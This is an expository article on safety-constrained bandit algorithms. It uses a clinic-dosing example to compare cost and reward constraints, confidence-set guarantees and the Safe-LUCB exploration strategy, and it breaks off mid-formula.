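# Bandit algorithms that cap the expected cost of each action, and how their safety guarantees fail

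## What does a safety-constrained bandit algorithm promise?

A bandit problem is a repeated choice in which a learner picks one action per round and observes the outcome of that action only. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because a gambler facing several machines that look alike can find out what each one pays only by playing it. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives medical trials as the original application, in which researchers wanted useful data about a treatment while doing as little harm as possible to the patients. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines, adverts and prices. Outcomes are random, so a single good result proves little. The learner has to use some rounds to try actions it knows little about (exploration) and others to take the action that looks best so far (exploitation).

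Exploration can cause harm, as when a clinic gives a patient a high dose to learn its effects. In a safety-constrained bandit problem, each action therefore produces both a reward, which the learner tries to maximize, and a cost, which it must control. The learner must keep the expected cost of every action at or below a known threshold τ. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) gives the examples of a drug that relieves a symptom but should not have too many side effects, and an app whose notifications raise engagement until users tire of them and opt out. The paper uses a stage-wise constraint, which must hold in every round. Other formulations limit the total or average cost across rounds instead.

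### A clinic chooses a dose

Suppose a clinic treats one patient per round and chooses a dose x between 0 and 1. The cost is a toxicity score that averages 0.5x at dose x. The clinic knows that average toxicity is proportional to the dose, but it doesn't know that the slope is 0.5. It has set the threshold at τ = 0.3, so the largest dose that satisfies the constraint is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The clinic has to learn this limit from its patients without exceeding it while learning.

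Patients who receive the same dose do not all react alike. The realized cost, which is the toxicity score of the patient in round t, is

C_t = 0.5x_t + ξ_t,

where ξ_t is noise that averages zero. The expected cost is the part without the noise, 0.5x_t, or the average score if the clinic could repeat the dose many times under the same conditions. Much of the research uses the general version of this line, C_t = ⟨x_t, μ*⟩ + ξ_t, in which x_t is a list of d numbers that describe the action, μ* is a list of d unknown weights, and the angle brackets mean "multiply item by item and add up". The clinic has d = 1 and μ* = 0.5. The reward follows the same pattern, with its own unknown weights θ* and its own noise.

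The theorems require the noise ξ to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are at most about as likely as under a normal distribution with a stated standard deviation R. Formally, given everything that happened before, the average of exp(αξ) must be at most exp(α²R²/2) for every real number α. If the noise has mean zero, normal noise with standard deviation R meets this condition with equality, and any bounded noise meets it for some R.

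Patients also differ in ways that the clinic can see before treatment, and this information is called the context of a round. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) describes a treatment model in which the context lists blood pressure, oxygen saturation and laboratory results. In that model, a patient with impaired kidneys can have a higher expected toxicity at a given dose and may need less of the drug. The patients in the running example are interchangeable, so the context can be ignored.

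It remains to measure how well the learner does. If the expected benefit simply equals the dose, the best dose under the constraint is 0.6, and a patient who receives 0.4 has lost 0.2 of expected benefit. Regret adds up these losses over T rounds:

Regret(T) = Σ_t ⟨x* − x_t, θ*⟩,

where x* is the best action among those that satisfy the constraint. (With contexts, x* can change from round to round.) A dose of 0.8 would contribute −0.2, so an algorithm can lower its regret by breaking the constraint, and a regret figure means little unless a safety guarantee comes with it. The reverse also holds. A clinic that gave everyone a dose of 0.2 would never break the constraint, and after 1,000 patients its regret would be 400. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, require as a bare minimum that regret divided by T tend to zero, which rules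 out standing still in this way. The better algorithms have regret that grows roughly as the square root of T, so that a hundred times as many patients bring about ten times the total loss.

### The guarantee in symbols and in words

The standard safety guarantee is

P( E[C_t | x_t] ≤ τ for every t = 1, …, T ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of the chosen action is at most τ in every round. For the clinic, this means that with probability at least 1 − δ, no patient receives a dose above 0.6. The designer picks the failure probability δ, and 0.05 or 0.01 would be ordinary choices. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) state essentially this requirement in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, as do Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*. The second paper starts from the same classical set-up, but its new results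 are for learners with access to a quantum computer. Its theorem has 1 − 3δ in place of 1 − δ. A designer can recover 1 − δ by using a δ one third as large.

Because "for every t" is inside the probability, δ bounds the chance of exceeding the limit even once in the whole run. If it were outside, δ would apply to each round separately, and with δ = 0.05 and 1,000 patients, the clinic could give 50 of them too much on average and still comply. As it is, if 100 clinics ran the algorithm independently, we would expect at least 95 of them never to exceed a dose of 0.6. The theorem doesn't limit how many patients the rest give too much, or by how much.

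A guarantee of this kind rests on a confidence set, the set of parameter values still compatible with the data at a stated confidence. After some number of patients, the clinic's data might be compatible with any slope from 0.4 to 0.6. The algorithm allows only doses that meet the cost limit of 0.3 for every slope in the set. A dose of 0.5 is acceptable because even the highest slope gives an expected cost of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. As long as the true slope lies in the set, no allowed dose can violate the constraint. If the set excludes the true slope, an allowed dose can exceed the limit. For example, if an unusually tolerant run of patients left the clinic with slopes from 0.35 to 0.45, it would accept doses up to 0.67, and the true expected cost at that highest dose is 0.33.

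Constructing such sets takes some care because the learner chooses each dose based on earlier outcomes, so the data points are not independent. Most of this work uses the construction that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári gave in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011). They first prove a bound on the accumulated noise that holds at a random stopping time, meaning a round picked by any rule that depends only on the past. They then apply it to the rule "stop at the first round in which the bound fails". The probability that this round ever arrives is at most δ, so the bound holds at all rounds together with probability at least 1 − δ. An older method divides δ among the rounds and adds up the failure probabilities, but then the sets must widen as the planned number of rounds grows, even for an action with no new data.

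In the form that the safe-bandit papers use, the radius of the confidence set at round t is

β_t = R √( d log( (1 + (t − 1)L²/λ) / δ ) ) + √λ S.

Here L is a bound on the size of the actions, S is a bound on the size of the unknown weights, and λ is a small positive constant that stabilizes the estimate. The uncertainty about the slope is β_t divided by a quantity that grows as data accumulate, so the set shrinks over time. The failure probability δ affects β_t only through the square root of a logarithm. With d = 1 and L = λ = 1 at round 1,000, reducing δ by a factor of a thousand, from 0.05 to 0.00005, increases the first term by only about 30%, whereas doubling R doubles it. Because δ can be made very small without widening the set much, a small δ is little indication of how far to trust the system.

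### What δ covers and what it leaves out

When the clinic gives a dose, it does not know the slope or how this patient will react. Noise in past outcomes can distort its estimate of the slope, and δ limits the probability of that. The guarantee does not cover the noise in this patient's outcome, because the expectation in the formula averages over it.

Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the clinic gives a dose of 0.6. The expected cost is exactly 0.3, so the constraint holds, but half of the patients at this dose have a toxicity score above 0.3, and about 2% have a score above 0.5. At the more cautious dose of 0.5, about 31% still exceed 0.3. None of these scores counts as a violation, and a smaller δ would not lower the percentages at a given dose. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that individual noisy costs need not satisfy the threshold. Papers on this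 form of constraint call an action "safe" if its expected cost is at most τ, so "safe with probability 95%" is easy to misread as a claim about 95% of patients.

Dragazis and Pacchiano use separate numbers for the two uncertainties. Here, δ is the probability that the estimate is wrong, and p, the tail probability, is the allowed chance that a single realized cost exceeds the threshold. The standard guarantee does not include p. Adding δ and p gives an upper bound on the probability that either event happens, but more data reduces only the first kind of uncertainty. It can narrow the range of slopes the clinic has to consider, but it doesn't make patients differ less from one another.

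If the cost only records whether a bad event happens, capping the expected cost caps the probability of that event. For example, if the cost is 1 when a patient has a toxic reaction and 0 otherwise, the constraint keeps the probability of a reaction at or below τ. Setting τ = 0.3 would still permit a toxic reaction in three patients out of ten, on average. Zhang and colleagues apply this kind of constraint to reading a quantum bit. A stronger microwave pulse makes the bit easier to read but can push it into a wrong energy level, and the learner must keep the probability of that below a limit.

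### The assumptions

The radius of the confidence set depends on R and S, which someone has to supply because the standard algorithms do not estimate them. Both belong to a set of assumptions that varies little from paper to paper.

| Assumption | What it requires | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Known noise scale | Sub-Gaussian noise, with a scale R that the learner knows | Scores scatter no more widely than the clinic supposes |
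| Bounded parameters | Weights no larger than a known S, actions no larger than L | The slope is below a known ceiling, say 1 |
| Correct model family | The true cost function is one of those the learner considers | Toxicity really is proportional to dose |
| Observed costs | A noisy reading of the cost after every action | The clinic measures each patient's toxicity before the next dose |
| Fixed cost function | The same μ* in every round | The slope is 0.5 for the first patient and for the last |
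| Known safe action | An action x₀ with expected cost c₀ below τ | The clinic knows that a dose of 0.2 is below the threshold |

Pacchiano and colleagues call knowledge of a safe action "absolutely necessary" in their setting, because the constraint applies from the first round, before any data exist. They also assume at first that the learner knows c₀ exactly, and later relax this assumption. In the clinic, knowing that the cost at dose 0.2 is 0.1 would reveal the slope, so it is more natural to follow Zhang and colleagues, whose learner knows that the action is safe but not by how much. The clinic therefore does not know that the true safety gap, τ − c₀, is 0.2.

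The model of Amani and colleagues is an exception to the requirement that the learner observe costs. The learner observes only its loss, but the constraint depends on the same unknown weights as the loss, through a known matrix, so the learner can use loss data to estimate both.

Of the six assumptions, the most important is probably that the model family is correct. When the clinic first gives a dose of 0.5, it has data only from patients at lower doses, and it relies on a straight line through those data to judge the new dose safe. Without some such link between actions, the problem has no solution. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the actions are unrelated, like three different drugs, the learner cannot learn the costs of the other two by giving the safe one, and trying either of them risks a violation.

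### Two kinds of false assurance

A safety guarantee can mislead if one of its assumptions is false. Suppose toxicity follows 0.5x only up to a dose of 0.4 and then climbs three times as steeply. A clinic that fitted its line to low doses will eventually accept a dose of 0.6, where the expected cost is 0.5. The mathematics is still correct, but it assumes a linear cost, so the 1 − δ guarantee no longer applies to this clinic. Noise wider than R, a slope that drifts over the years, or toxicity readings that are systematically too low can have the same effect.

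A guarantee can also mislead when every assumption is true and every chosen dose satisfies the constraint, because it limits only the expected cost of each action, while the harm may come from a single bad reaction or from the combined damage of many acceptable doses. Better data and a better model help when an assumption is false, but here they do not help and can make things worse. At the clinic's starting dose of 0.2, with the same noise as before, about 2% of patients have a toxicity above 0.3. As the clinic learns the slope, it raises the dose towards 0.6, where half of patients exceed that level even though the guarantee still holds.

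## Which quantities do the existing formulations constrain?

Papers call bandit algorithms "safe" under several different constraints, including a limit on the expected cost of each action. Other constraints limit the average cost of a random choice among actions, or a total that builds up over the run. Some require a minimum reward and involve no separate cost. A sequence of doses can satisfy one constraint and violate another, so it matters which one a theorem covers. In the formulas below, c_t is the expected cost of the action in round t, r_t is its expected reward, and C_t is still the realized cost.

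### The cost of an action or the cost of a policy

The clinic in the running example has to satisfy

c_t = ⟨x_t, μ*⟩ ≤ τ for every t.

Amani and colleagues studied this constraint and gave power grids as one example. An operator who sets electricity prices to steer demand has to learn how customers respond, but the grid must stay within its operating limits in every round, including the early ones. Pacchiano and colleagues gave the example of a recommendation system that should not suggest an item customers are likely to click if it makes them watch less or stay away afterwards.

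A learner can also choose at random. A policy π_t assigns a probability to each available action, and the learner draws x_t from it. Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, limit the average over this draw:

E_{x∼π_t}[⟨x, μ*⟩] ≤ τ for every t.

Suppose the clinic stocks only two tablets, with doses of 0.2 and 1.0 and expected costs of 0.1 and 0.5. If the limit of 0.3 applies to each action, every patient gets the weak tablet, and the expected benefit is 0.2. If the limit applies to the policy, the clinic may toss a fair coin to choose the tablet for each patient. The expected cost is then 0.3 and the expected benefit is 0.6, three times as much, but half of the patients receive a dose whose expected cost is 0.5. The reason for relaxing the constraint is this gain in reward. In the 2024 paper, Pacchiano and colleagues argue that the per-action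 version often makes the learner too cautious.

The gain from randomizing depends on gaps between the available actions. If the clinic could give any dose between 0 and 1, it could replace the coin toss with a dose of 0.6 for everyone, which has the same expected cost and benefit. The same substitution works whenever reward and cost are linear and any blend of two available actions is also available. It does not work with a finite list of unrelated actions. For that case, Pacchiano and colleagues show that with m cost constraints some optimal policy uses at most m + 1 actions, so a single cost limit never requires randomizing over more than two.

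The 2024 paper calls the per-action constraint "high probability" and the policy-level constraint "in expectation", but the guarantees for both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. "In expectation" refers to the average over the learner's own random draw.

### A minimum reward instead of a maximum cost

When a learner takes over from a system that already works, the main worry may be that its experiments will make results worse. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require in each round that

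P( r_t ≥ b ) ≥ 1 − δ_t,

where the floor b lies below b₀, a known lower bound on the expected reward of a baseline action. The difference b₀ − b is the expected reward that the learner may give up in one round in order to explore. Their example is a clinical trial that looks for the best mixture of several treatments, with the best mixture known so far as the baseline.

Formally, a floor on reward is a cap on cost, with the cost defined as minus the reward and τ as −b. But the action with the highest expected reward always satisfies a floor set below the baseline, so the floor only restricts how the learner reaches that action. With a separate cost, the most rewarding action may be permanently forbidden, as the dose of 1.0 is in the clinic.

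Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, tie the floor to what the baseline would have earned in the same round:

r_t ≥ (1 − α) r_{b,t} for every t.

Here r_{b,t} is the baseline's expected reward in round t, and α is the share of it that the learner may sacrifice. If the baseline's reward never changes, the constraint is again a fixed floor. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) still uses this per-round form. Moradipari and colleagues intend the constraint for recommendation systems that should never show a user something they would strongly dislike, and for trials of new therapies. In the trials, the constraint covers only a therapy's expected reward, not each patient's response, so they claim too much when they write that such experimentation "does not cause harm to any single patient's health".

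Most work with baselines constrains the running total instead. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new content for its website but cannot afford, at any point in time, to have lost more than 10% of the revenue that its present page would have brought in. With α = 0.1, the constraint is

r_1 + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α)(r_{b,1} + … + r_{b,t}) for every t.

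Researchers call problems with this constraint conservative bandits. Wu and colleagues study a baseline that is one fixed action with a constant expected reward. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the problem to contexts, so the baseline can be a company's whole existing strategy, whose reward varies from round to round.

The learner experiments by drawing on a surplus of reward above the required average. Suppose the present page has an expected reward of 0.5 per visitor, which makes the required average 0.45. Each visitor who sees this page adds 0.05 to the surplus. Showing a page with an expected reward of 0.2 subtracts 0.25, the surplus from five visits to the present page. An untested page might produce no reward, and Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, assumes that it will. It therefore shows the present page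 to the first nine visitors before trying a new one on the tenth. The guaranteed total is then 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, which equals the required 10 × 0.45.

Before each new experiment, the algorithm also recalculates the surplus with its latest estimates. Once the data show that a page earns something, a past experiment with that page that first counted as worthless counts for more, and the surplus grows. Kazerouni and colleagues apply the same kind of check in the linear setting. They add the known rewards of all baseline rounds to the lowest total that the confidence set allows for the other rounds, including the one about to start. If the sum is too small, the learner plays the baseline.

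A simpler method would build the whole surplus at the start. If an ordinary bandit algorithm could lose up to 100 units of reward over the run, the company would show its present page to the first 100/0.05 = 2,000 visitors and then experiment without restriction. Wu and colleagues show that this method multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αr_b), whereas interleaving baseline rounds with experiments only adds a term to it. In the linear setting of Kazerouni and colleagues, the added term does not grow with the number of rounds. Wu and colleagues also find that requiring the company to meet its revenue target only at the end of the run, rather than throughout, would not improve the worst-case bound.

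Some papers, such as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020), place the same requirement on the rewards that actually occur, so whether an algorithm meets it depends partly on chance. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, for its own more general setting, that even the best possible policy can violate such a condition through bad luck.

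### Budgets and running totals of cost

A cost can also be something that the learner uses up, such as money or stock. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Bandits with Knapsacks*, give the learner a fixed budget B of each resource for the whole run. Play stops when the total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget, so for one resource the constraint is

C_1 + … + C_T ≤ B,

with realized costs on the left. In one of their examples, a shop has B items to sell to T customers who arrive one after another. The actions are prices, the reward is the revenue from a sale, and each sale uses up one item. Another example is an advertiser who pays for each click and has a fixed sum to spend.

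In an ordinary bandit problem the best strategy repeats the best action. With budgets, a mixture can do far better. Take two resources with ten units each and two actions that both earn 1, where each action uses one unit of a different resource. A learner that always plays the same action earns 10 before its resource runs out, and one that alternates earns 20. With d resources the factor is d. The algorithm therefore has to search over mixtures, and its regret compares it with the best strategy that knows all the distributions in advance, whose total expected reward is OPT. With m actions, the regret is at most of order

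√(m·OPT) + OPT·√(m/B),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on OPT because a bound in terms of T could be worthless. A shop with ten items priced at no more than 1 can never earn more than 10, so with a million customers a regret bound of √T = 1,000 would tell its owner nothing.

In the basic model, actions can only use up resources. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) also allows negative costs, so an action can restore part of the budget.

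A total budget does not control when the learner spends it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, ask for a running total that is acceptable at every round. If we measure cost against the threshold, their constraint is

E[ C_1 + … + C_t ] ≤ tτ for every t.

Their algorithm may violate the constraint in early rounds, but after a number of rounds that does not depend on T, the violation is zero. It also chooses each action using the current costs of all actions, which the clinic does not know beforehand.

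Elumar, Tekin and Yağan (2025), in *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks*, drop the expectation. Their constraint,

C_1 + … + C_t ≤ tτ for every t,

has to hold for every sequence of realized costs, with no failure probability. Among their examples is a satellite that collects solar energy at a constant rate, stores the surplus in a battery and cannot use energy it does not have. Such certainty is possible because each cost lies between 0 and 1 and the learner can always skip a round at no cost. With τ = 0.3, it skips three rounds, and in the fourth it can try any action, because the allowance has reached 1.2 and no action can cost more than 1.

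A learner that always used its full cost allowance would have to skip often, so the algorithm of Elumar and colleagues leaves a little of the allowance unused. They also suggest clinical trials as an application, with side effects as the cost. Assigning zero cost to a skip is harder to justify there, since an untreated patient may suffer harm that a toxicity score does not measure.

### Violations that the learner may commit

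A formulation can also permit violations and count them. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, define the total violation, for a single cost, as

V_T = Σ_t max(0, c(π_t) − τ),

where c(π_t) is the expected cost of the policy in round t. Taking the maximum inside the sum prevents a cheap round from cancelling an expensive one. Liu and colleagues add up the costs first and then take the positive part, so in their measure cheap rounds do cancel expensive ones.

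For this "soft" setting, Bollini and colleagues prove that V_T grows roughly as the square root of T. If the bound were exactly √T, it would allow a total of 100 over 10,000 patients, enough for 500 of them to receive a dose whose expected cost is 0.2 above the threshold. In their "hard" setting the constraint must hold in every round with high probability. It still applies to the policy, however, so a single action that the learner draws can exceed the threshold even there. (The paper's own contribution is a different property, replicability: two runs with the same internal random numbers should make the same choices with high probability.)

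### Five patients under each constraint

Suppose the clinic can again use its full range of doses and gives five patients doses of 0.4, 0.2, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6. The expected costs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which total 1.4, and the expected benefit of each dose equals the dose. The threshold is 0.3, so the total budget is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. The clinic's customary dose is 0.4, and with α = 0.3 the reward constraints require 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 per patient. Assume there is no noise, so that realized and expected costs are equal and all the constraints can be compared directly. The last column of the table shows the same doses reordered with the largest first.

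| Constraint | Condition | 0.4, 0.2, 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of each action | c_t ≤ 0.3 | Fails in round 3 | Fails in round 1 |
| Expected cost of the policy | c(π_t) ≤ 0.3 | Depends on how the clinic chose the dose in round 3 | Depends on how the clinic chose the dose in round 1 |
| Running total of cost at every round | c_1 + … + c_t ≤ 0.3t | Holds | Fails in rounds 1 and 2 |
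| Total budget | c_1 + … + c_5 ≤ 1.5 | Holds | Holds |
| Minimum reward in each round | r_t ≥ 0.28 | Fails in round 2 | Fails in round 3 |
| Running total of reward at every round | r_1 + … + r_t ≥ 0.28t | Holds | Holds |
| Counted violations | Σ max(0, c_t − 0.3) | Total of 0.2 | Total of 0.2 |

The policy entries depend on how the clinic chose the dose. If it chose 1.0 outright, its policy had an expected cost of 0.5 and violated the constraint. If it tossed a fair coin between 0.2 and 1.0 and got 1.0, its policy had an expected cost of 0.3 and satisfied the constraint. The patient receives the same dose either way, so checking a policy-level constraint requires a record of the probabilities as well as the doses. The row for counted violations assumes that the clinic chose every dose outright.

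### How past rounds change the permitted actions

Under the per-action constraint, the clinic may give any patient any dose up to 0.6, regardless of what it gave earlier patients. Amani et al. and Pacchiano et al. both use this independence from history to distinguish their constraint from budgets and conservative bandits.

A running total works differently. In round t, the next action may have an expected cost of up to

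tτ − (c_1 + … + c_{t−1}).

After doses of 0.4 and 0.2, the clinic has used 0.3 of the 0.9 in expected cost allowed by the third round. The third dose may therefore have an expected cost of up to 0.6, which permits even the largest dose. If the first two patients had each received 0.6, only 0.3 would remain, and the third patient could receive no more than 0.6. The third patient's limit thus depends on how cautiously the clinic treated the first two. The constraint does not settle whether low doses for some patients can justify a high dose for another.

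With a total budget of 1.5, the clinic could give a dose of 1.0 to each of the first three patients and have nothing left for the last two. Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that this makes exploration harder to plan, because an experiment that uses much of the budget also restricts the learner in later rounds. In conservative bandits, the reward earned so far likewise affects which choices are allowed later. After a first dose of 0.4, the clinic is 0.12 above the required total, so the second patient's dose may fall to 0.16.

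History also matters under the per-action constraint, but only through what earlier patients' results reveal about the slope. The clinic can only give doses that meet the limit for every slope in its confidence set, and these permitted doses change as results come in. Two clinics with the same confidence set may give the same doses, even if one has caused far more toxicity so far. Under a running total, the clinic with the higher total would have to be more cautious. The permitted doses can also change because a new patient has weaker kidneys, or because the baseline does better in one context than in another, but neither change results from the clinic's earlier choices.

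### Which constraints imply which

Several of the constraints follow from one another, provided that they share the same threshold and the same baseline:

- A limit on every action implies the limit on the policy. If every action that the policy can draw has an expected cost of at most τ, so does their weighted average.
- A limit on the policy in every round implies the limit on the running total of expected cost. Add up the inequalities for rounds 1 to t.
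- A limit on the running total at every round implies a total budget of Tτ. Take t = T.
- A limit on the realized running total that holds for every possible sequence of costs implies the limit on its expectation. A quantity that never exceeds tτ cannot average more than tτ.
- A minimum reward in every round implies the minimum on the running total of reward, again by adding up the inequalities.
- The counted violation V_T is zero exactly when the policy-level constraint holds in every round, because a sum of terms that are never negative is zero only if every term is zero.

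None of the first five steps works in reverse. The coin toss between 0.2 and 1.0 satisfies the policy-level constraint but can produce an action that breaks the per-action limit. The first order in the table keeps the running total within its limit, but its third dose would break the policy-level limit if the clinic chose it outright. The second order stays within the total budget but exceeds the running limit in the first two rounds. For the step from realized to expected totals, a single dose of 0.6 is a counterexample, because its expected cost equals the limit but, with the usual noise, half of the patients exceed it. For rewards, both orders meet the running-total constraint but include a dose below the floor. Liu and colleagues place their constraint between the per-action limit and the total budget in a diagram they offer as a conceptual picture. The additions above prove that ordering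 for expected costs.

Failure probabilities complicate some of these steps. If the per-action limit holds in all rounds together with probability 1 − δ, the limits on the running totals of expected cost hold with the same probability, because they follow from adding the per-round inequalities. But the constraint of Liu and colleagues is an average over all runs, including those in which the confidence set fails. If costs lie between 0 and 1, those runs can raise the average cost per round to (1 − δ)τ + δ. With τ = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, that is 0.307, slightly above the threshold.

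Khezeli and Bitar give each round its own failure probability δ_t. They show that if these sum to at most δ, meeting the floor b = (1 − α)b₀ in every round satisfies the conservative constraint with probability at least 1 − δ. They describe conservative constraints as a special case of their per-round constraint, which is misleading because the per-round constraint implies the cumulative one but not the reverse.

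Satisfying the cost constraints does not guarantee satisfying the reward constraints, or vice versa, unless the cost is defined as the loss of reward. A clinic that gave every patient a dose of 1.0 would satisfy every baseline constraint in the table, with an expected toxicity of 0.5 for each patient. If the clinic gave everyone 0.2 instead, it would satisfy every cost constraint but fail both reward constraints from the first patient on.

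## How does an algorithm stay under the threshold while it learns?

When the expected cost is linear in the action, the algorithms all begin each round by estimating the cost weights from past outcomes. They then work out how far off the estimate could be and rule out every action whose expected cost might exceed the threshold. The actions that remain form the certified set. At first this set is usually small and leaves out the best action, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they avoid getting stuck inside it.

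### From past costs to a certified set

By round t, the learner has a list of earlier actions x_s and their realized costs C_s. It fits weights to them by regularized least squares, which picks the v that minimizes

Σ_s (C_s − ⟨x_s, v⟩)² + λ‖v‖².

The first part is the squared error of the fit. The second is a small penalty on large weights, without which the first few rounds would often have no unique solution. The minimizer is

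μ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_s C_s x_s, with V_t = λI + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ.

The matrix V_t measures how thoroughly the learner has tested each direction. For the clinic, which has one drug, it is λ plus the sum of the squared doses. One patient at 0.6 therefore adds as much as nine patients at 0.2. The learner gets more information from the higher dose because the effect is three times as large and the noise is the same.

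The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. Suppose 25 patients have received a dose of 0.2 and their toxicity averaged exactly 0.1. With λ = 1, the clinic's estimate is 0.25, half the true slope. If the clinic relied on this estimate, it would approve doses that are far too high. The term √λ S in the radius β_t allows for this error.

The confidence set at round t contains every v with

‖v − μ̂_t‖_{V_t} ≤ β_t, where ‖y‖_V means √(yᵀVy).

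With one drug, the confidence set is an interval around the estimate with half-width β_t/√V_t. When there are several weights, it is an ellipsoid, narrow in the directions the learner has tested often and wide in the others.

The pessimistic cost of an action is the highest expected cost that any weights in this set would give it. The learner does not have to try them all, because the maximum has a formula:

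⟨x, μ̂_t⟩ + β_t ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which ⟨x, v − μ̂_t⟩ is at most ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} times ‖v − μ̂_t‖_{V_t}, with equality at some point v on the surface of the ellipsoid. The certified set consists of all available actions whose pessimistic cost is at most τ. For the clinic, the largest certified dose is 0.3 divided by the highest slope in the interval.

| Estimated slope | Half-width | Highest slope in the set | Largest certified dose |
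|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Near 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A clinic that knows only that the slope is at most 1 can give 0.3, the dose in the first row, before it has treated anyone. It needs about 240 patients at a dose of 0.3, or about 560 at a dose of 0.2, to reach the second row with a noise scale of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. Progress then slows because the half-width shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of patients. Certifying a dose of 0.59 would take more than 10,000 patients, even if all of them received almost that much.

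The certified set can also shrink. After a run of bad reactions the estimate rises, and a dose that the clinic could give last week may no longer qualify. Amani and colleagues point out that the algorithm can prevent this by keeping only the weights that lie in every confidence set so far. If all the sets contain the true weights, their intersection does too, so the guarantee is unchanged and certified actions stay certified.

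### Choosing an action inside the set

Always taking the certified action with the highest estimated reward would be a mistake, because the learner might never test an action that looked poor on thin data. Most of the algorithms here act on optimism instead. They estimate the reward weights in the same way as the cost weights and choose the certified action with the highest optimistic reward,

⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}.

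The term added to the reward estimate is the same as in the pessimistic cost, but here uncertainty counts in an action's favour instead of against it. If the optimism is wrong, the learner gains data that correct it.

With one drug whose benefit rises with the dose, the rule is to give the largest certified dose. Near the limit, a half-width of w lowers that dose by about 1.2w. After t patients at doses close to 0.6, w is about β/(0.6√t), so the next patient loses about 2β/√t of benefit. Over T patients, the loss totals about 4β√T. With β = 0.5 and 10,000 patients, the total is 200, or 0.02 per patient. Regret is therefore of order √T, and the clinic never exceeds the limit as long as its confidence sets hold.

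### When the best action is not yet certified

Optimism can fail once there is more than one direction to explore. Suppose the clinic obtains a second drug, and each patient receives one drug or the other. The clinic knows the old drug well. Its best dose is 0.6, which gives a benefit of 0.6. One unit of the new drug has a toxicity of 0.3 and a benefit of 0.8, so a full dose of 1 is within the limit and is the best treatment.

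The clinic has given the new drug to a few patients. Its estimates are exactly right, but each has a confidence interval with a half-width of 0.7. The toxicity could therefore be as high as 1.0 per unit, so the clinic can certify the new drug only up to a dose of 0.3. At that dose the optimistic reward is 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 from the old drug. The next patient therefore receives the old drug, the clinic learns nothing about the new one, and the same thing happens with the patient after that. Every patient loses 0.2 of expected benefit, so after 1,000 patients the regret is 200 and still growing linearly.

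Without a cost limit this could not happen. The full dose of the new drug would be available, and its optimistic reward of 1.5 would win at once. Amani and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the regret of a round into two parts, which in terms of rewards are:

- the optimistic reward of the chosen action minus its true reward;
- the true reward of the best action minus the optimistic reward of the chosen action.

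The first part shrinks as the learner tests the actions it chooses. In an ordinary bandit problem the second part is never positive, because the best action is among the candidates and its optimistic reward is at least its true reward. Under a safety constraint the best action may be missing from the certified set, so the second part can be positive. Amani and colleagues call it the "regret of safety". In the two-drug example it is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in every round. Much of the later work develops different ways to control this term.

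### Safe-LUCB explores first

Safe-LUCB (linear upper confidence bound), the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, begins with pure exploration. The algorithm starts with an upper bound S on the size of the weights, and some actions are small enough to satisfy the constraint for any weights within that bound. For the clinic, these are the doses up to 0.3. During the first T′ rounds, the algorithm picks at random from these actions so that its data cover every direction. It then switches to optimistic choices within the certified set.

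In the two-drug example, a fairly short exploration phase would be enough. Once the half-width for the new drug falls below 0.2, its optimistic reward at the largest certified dose exceeds 0.6, and the ordinary rule starts to choose it. But the clinic cannot know the 0.2 threshold beforehand, because it depends on the true slopes. Exploration is also slower in higher dimensions. In ten dimensions, random actions of length 0.3 add an average of 0.3²/10 = 0.009 per round to the record of each direction, whereas a single drug at that dose adds 0.09.

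The theorem has two cases, depending on how close the best action is to the limit. If the new drug had a toxicity of 0.25 per unit, its full dose would have an expected cost of 0.25, leaving a margin of 0.05. The clinic could then certify the full dose after finitely many patients. If the margin is known, the exploration phase can be made long enough that, with high probability, the best action is certified from then on. The required length grows only logarithmically with T, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin requires about four times as much exploration. After this phase the regret of safety disappears, and the total regret is of order √T, as in an unconstrained problem.

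If the best action lies exactly on the limit, as it does for both drugs in the example, no finite amount of data certifies it. Exploring for T′ rounds costs up to order T′ in regret. It leaves an uncertainty of about 1/√T′, which can cost that much again in each remaining round. The total is therefore of order

T′ + T/√T′,

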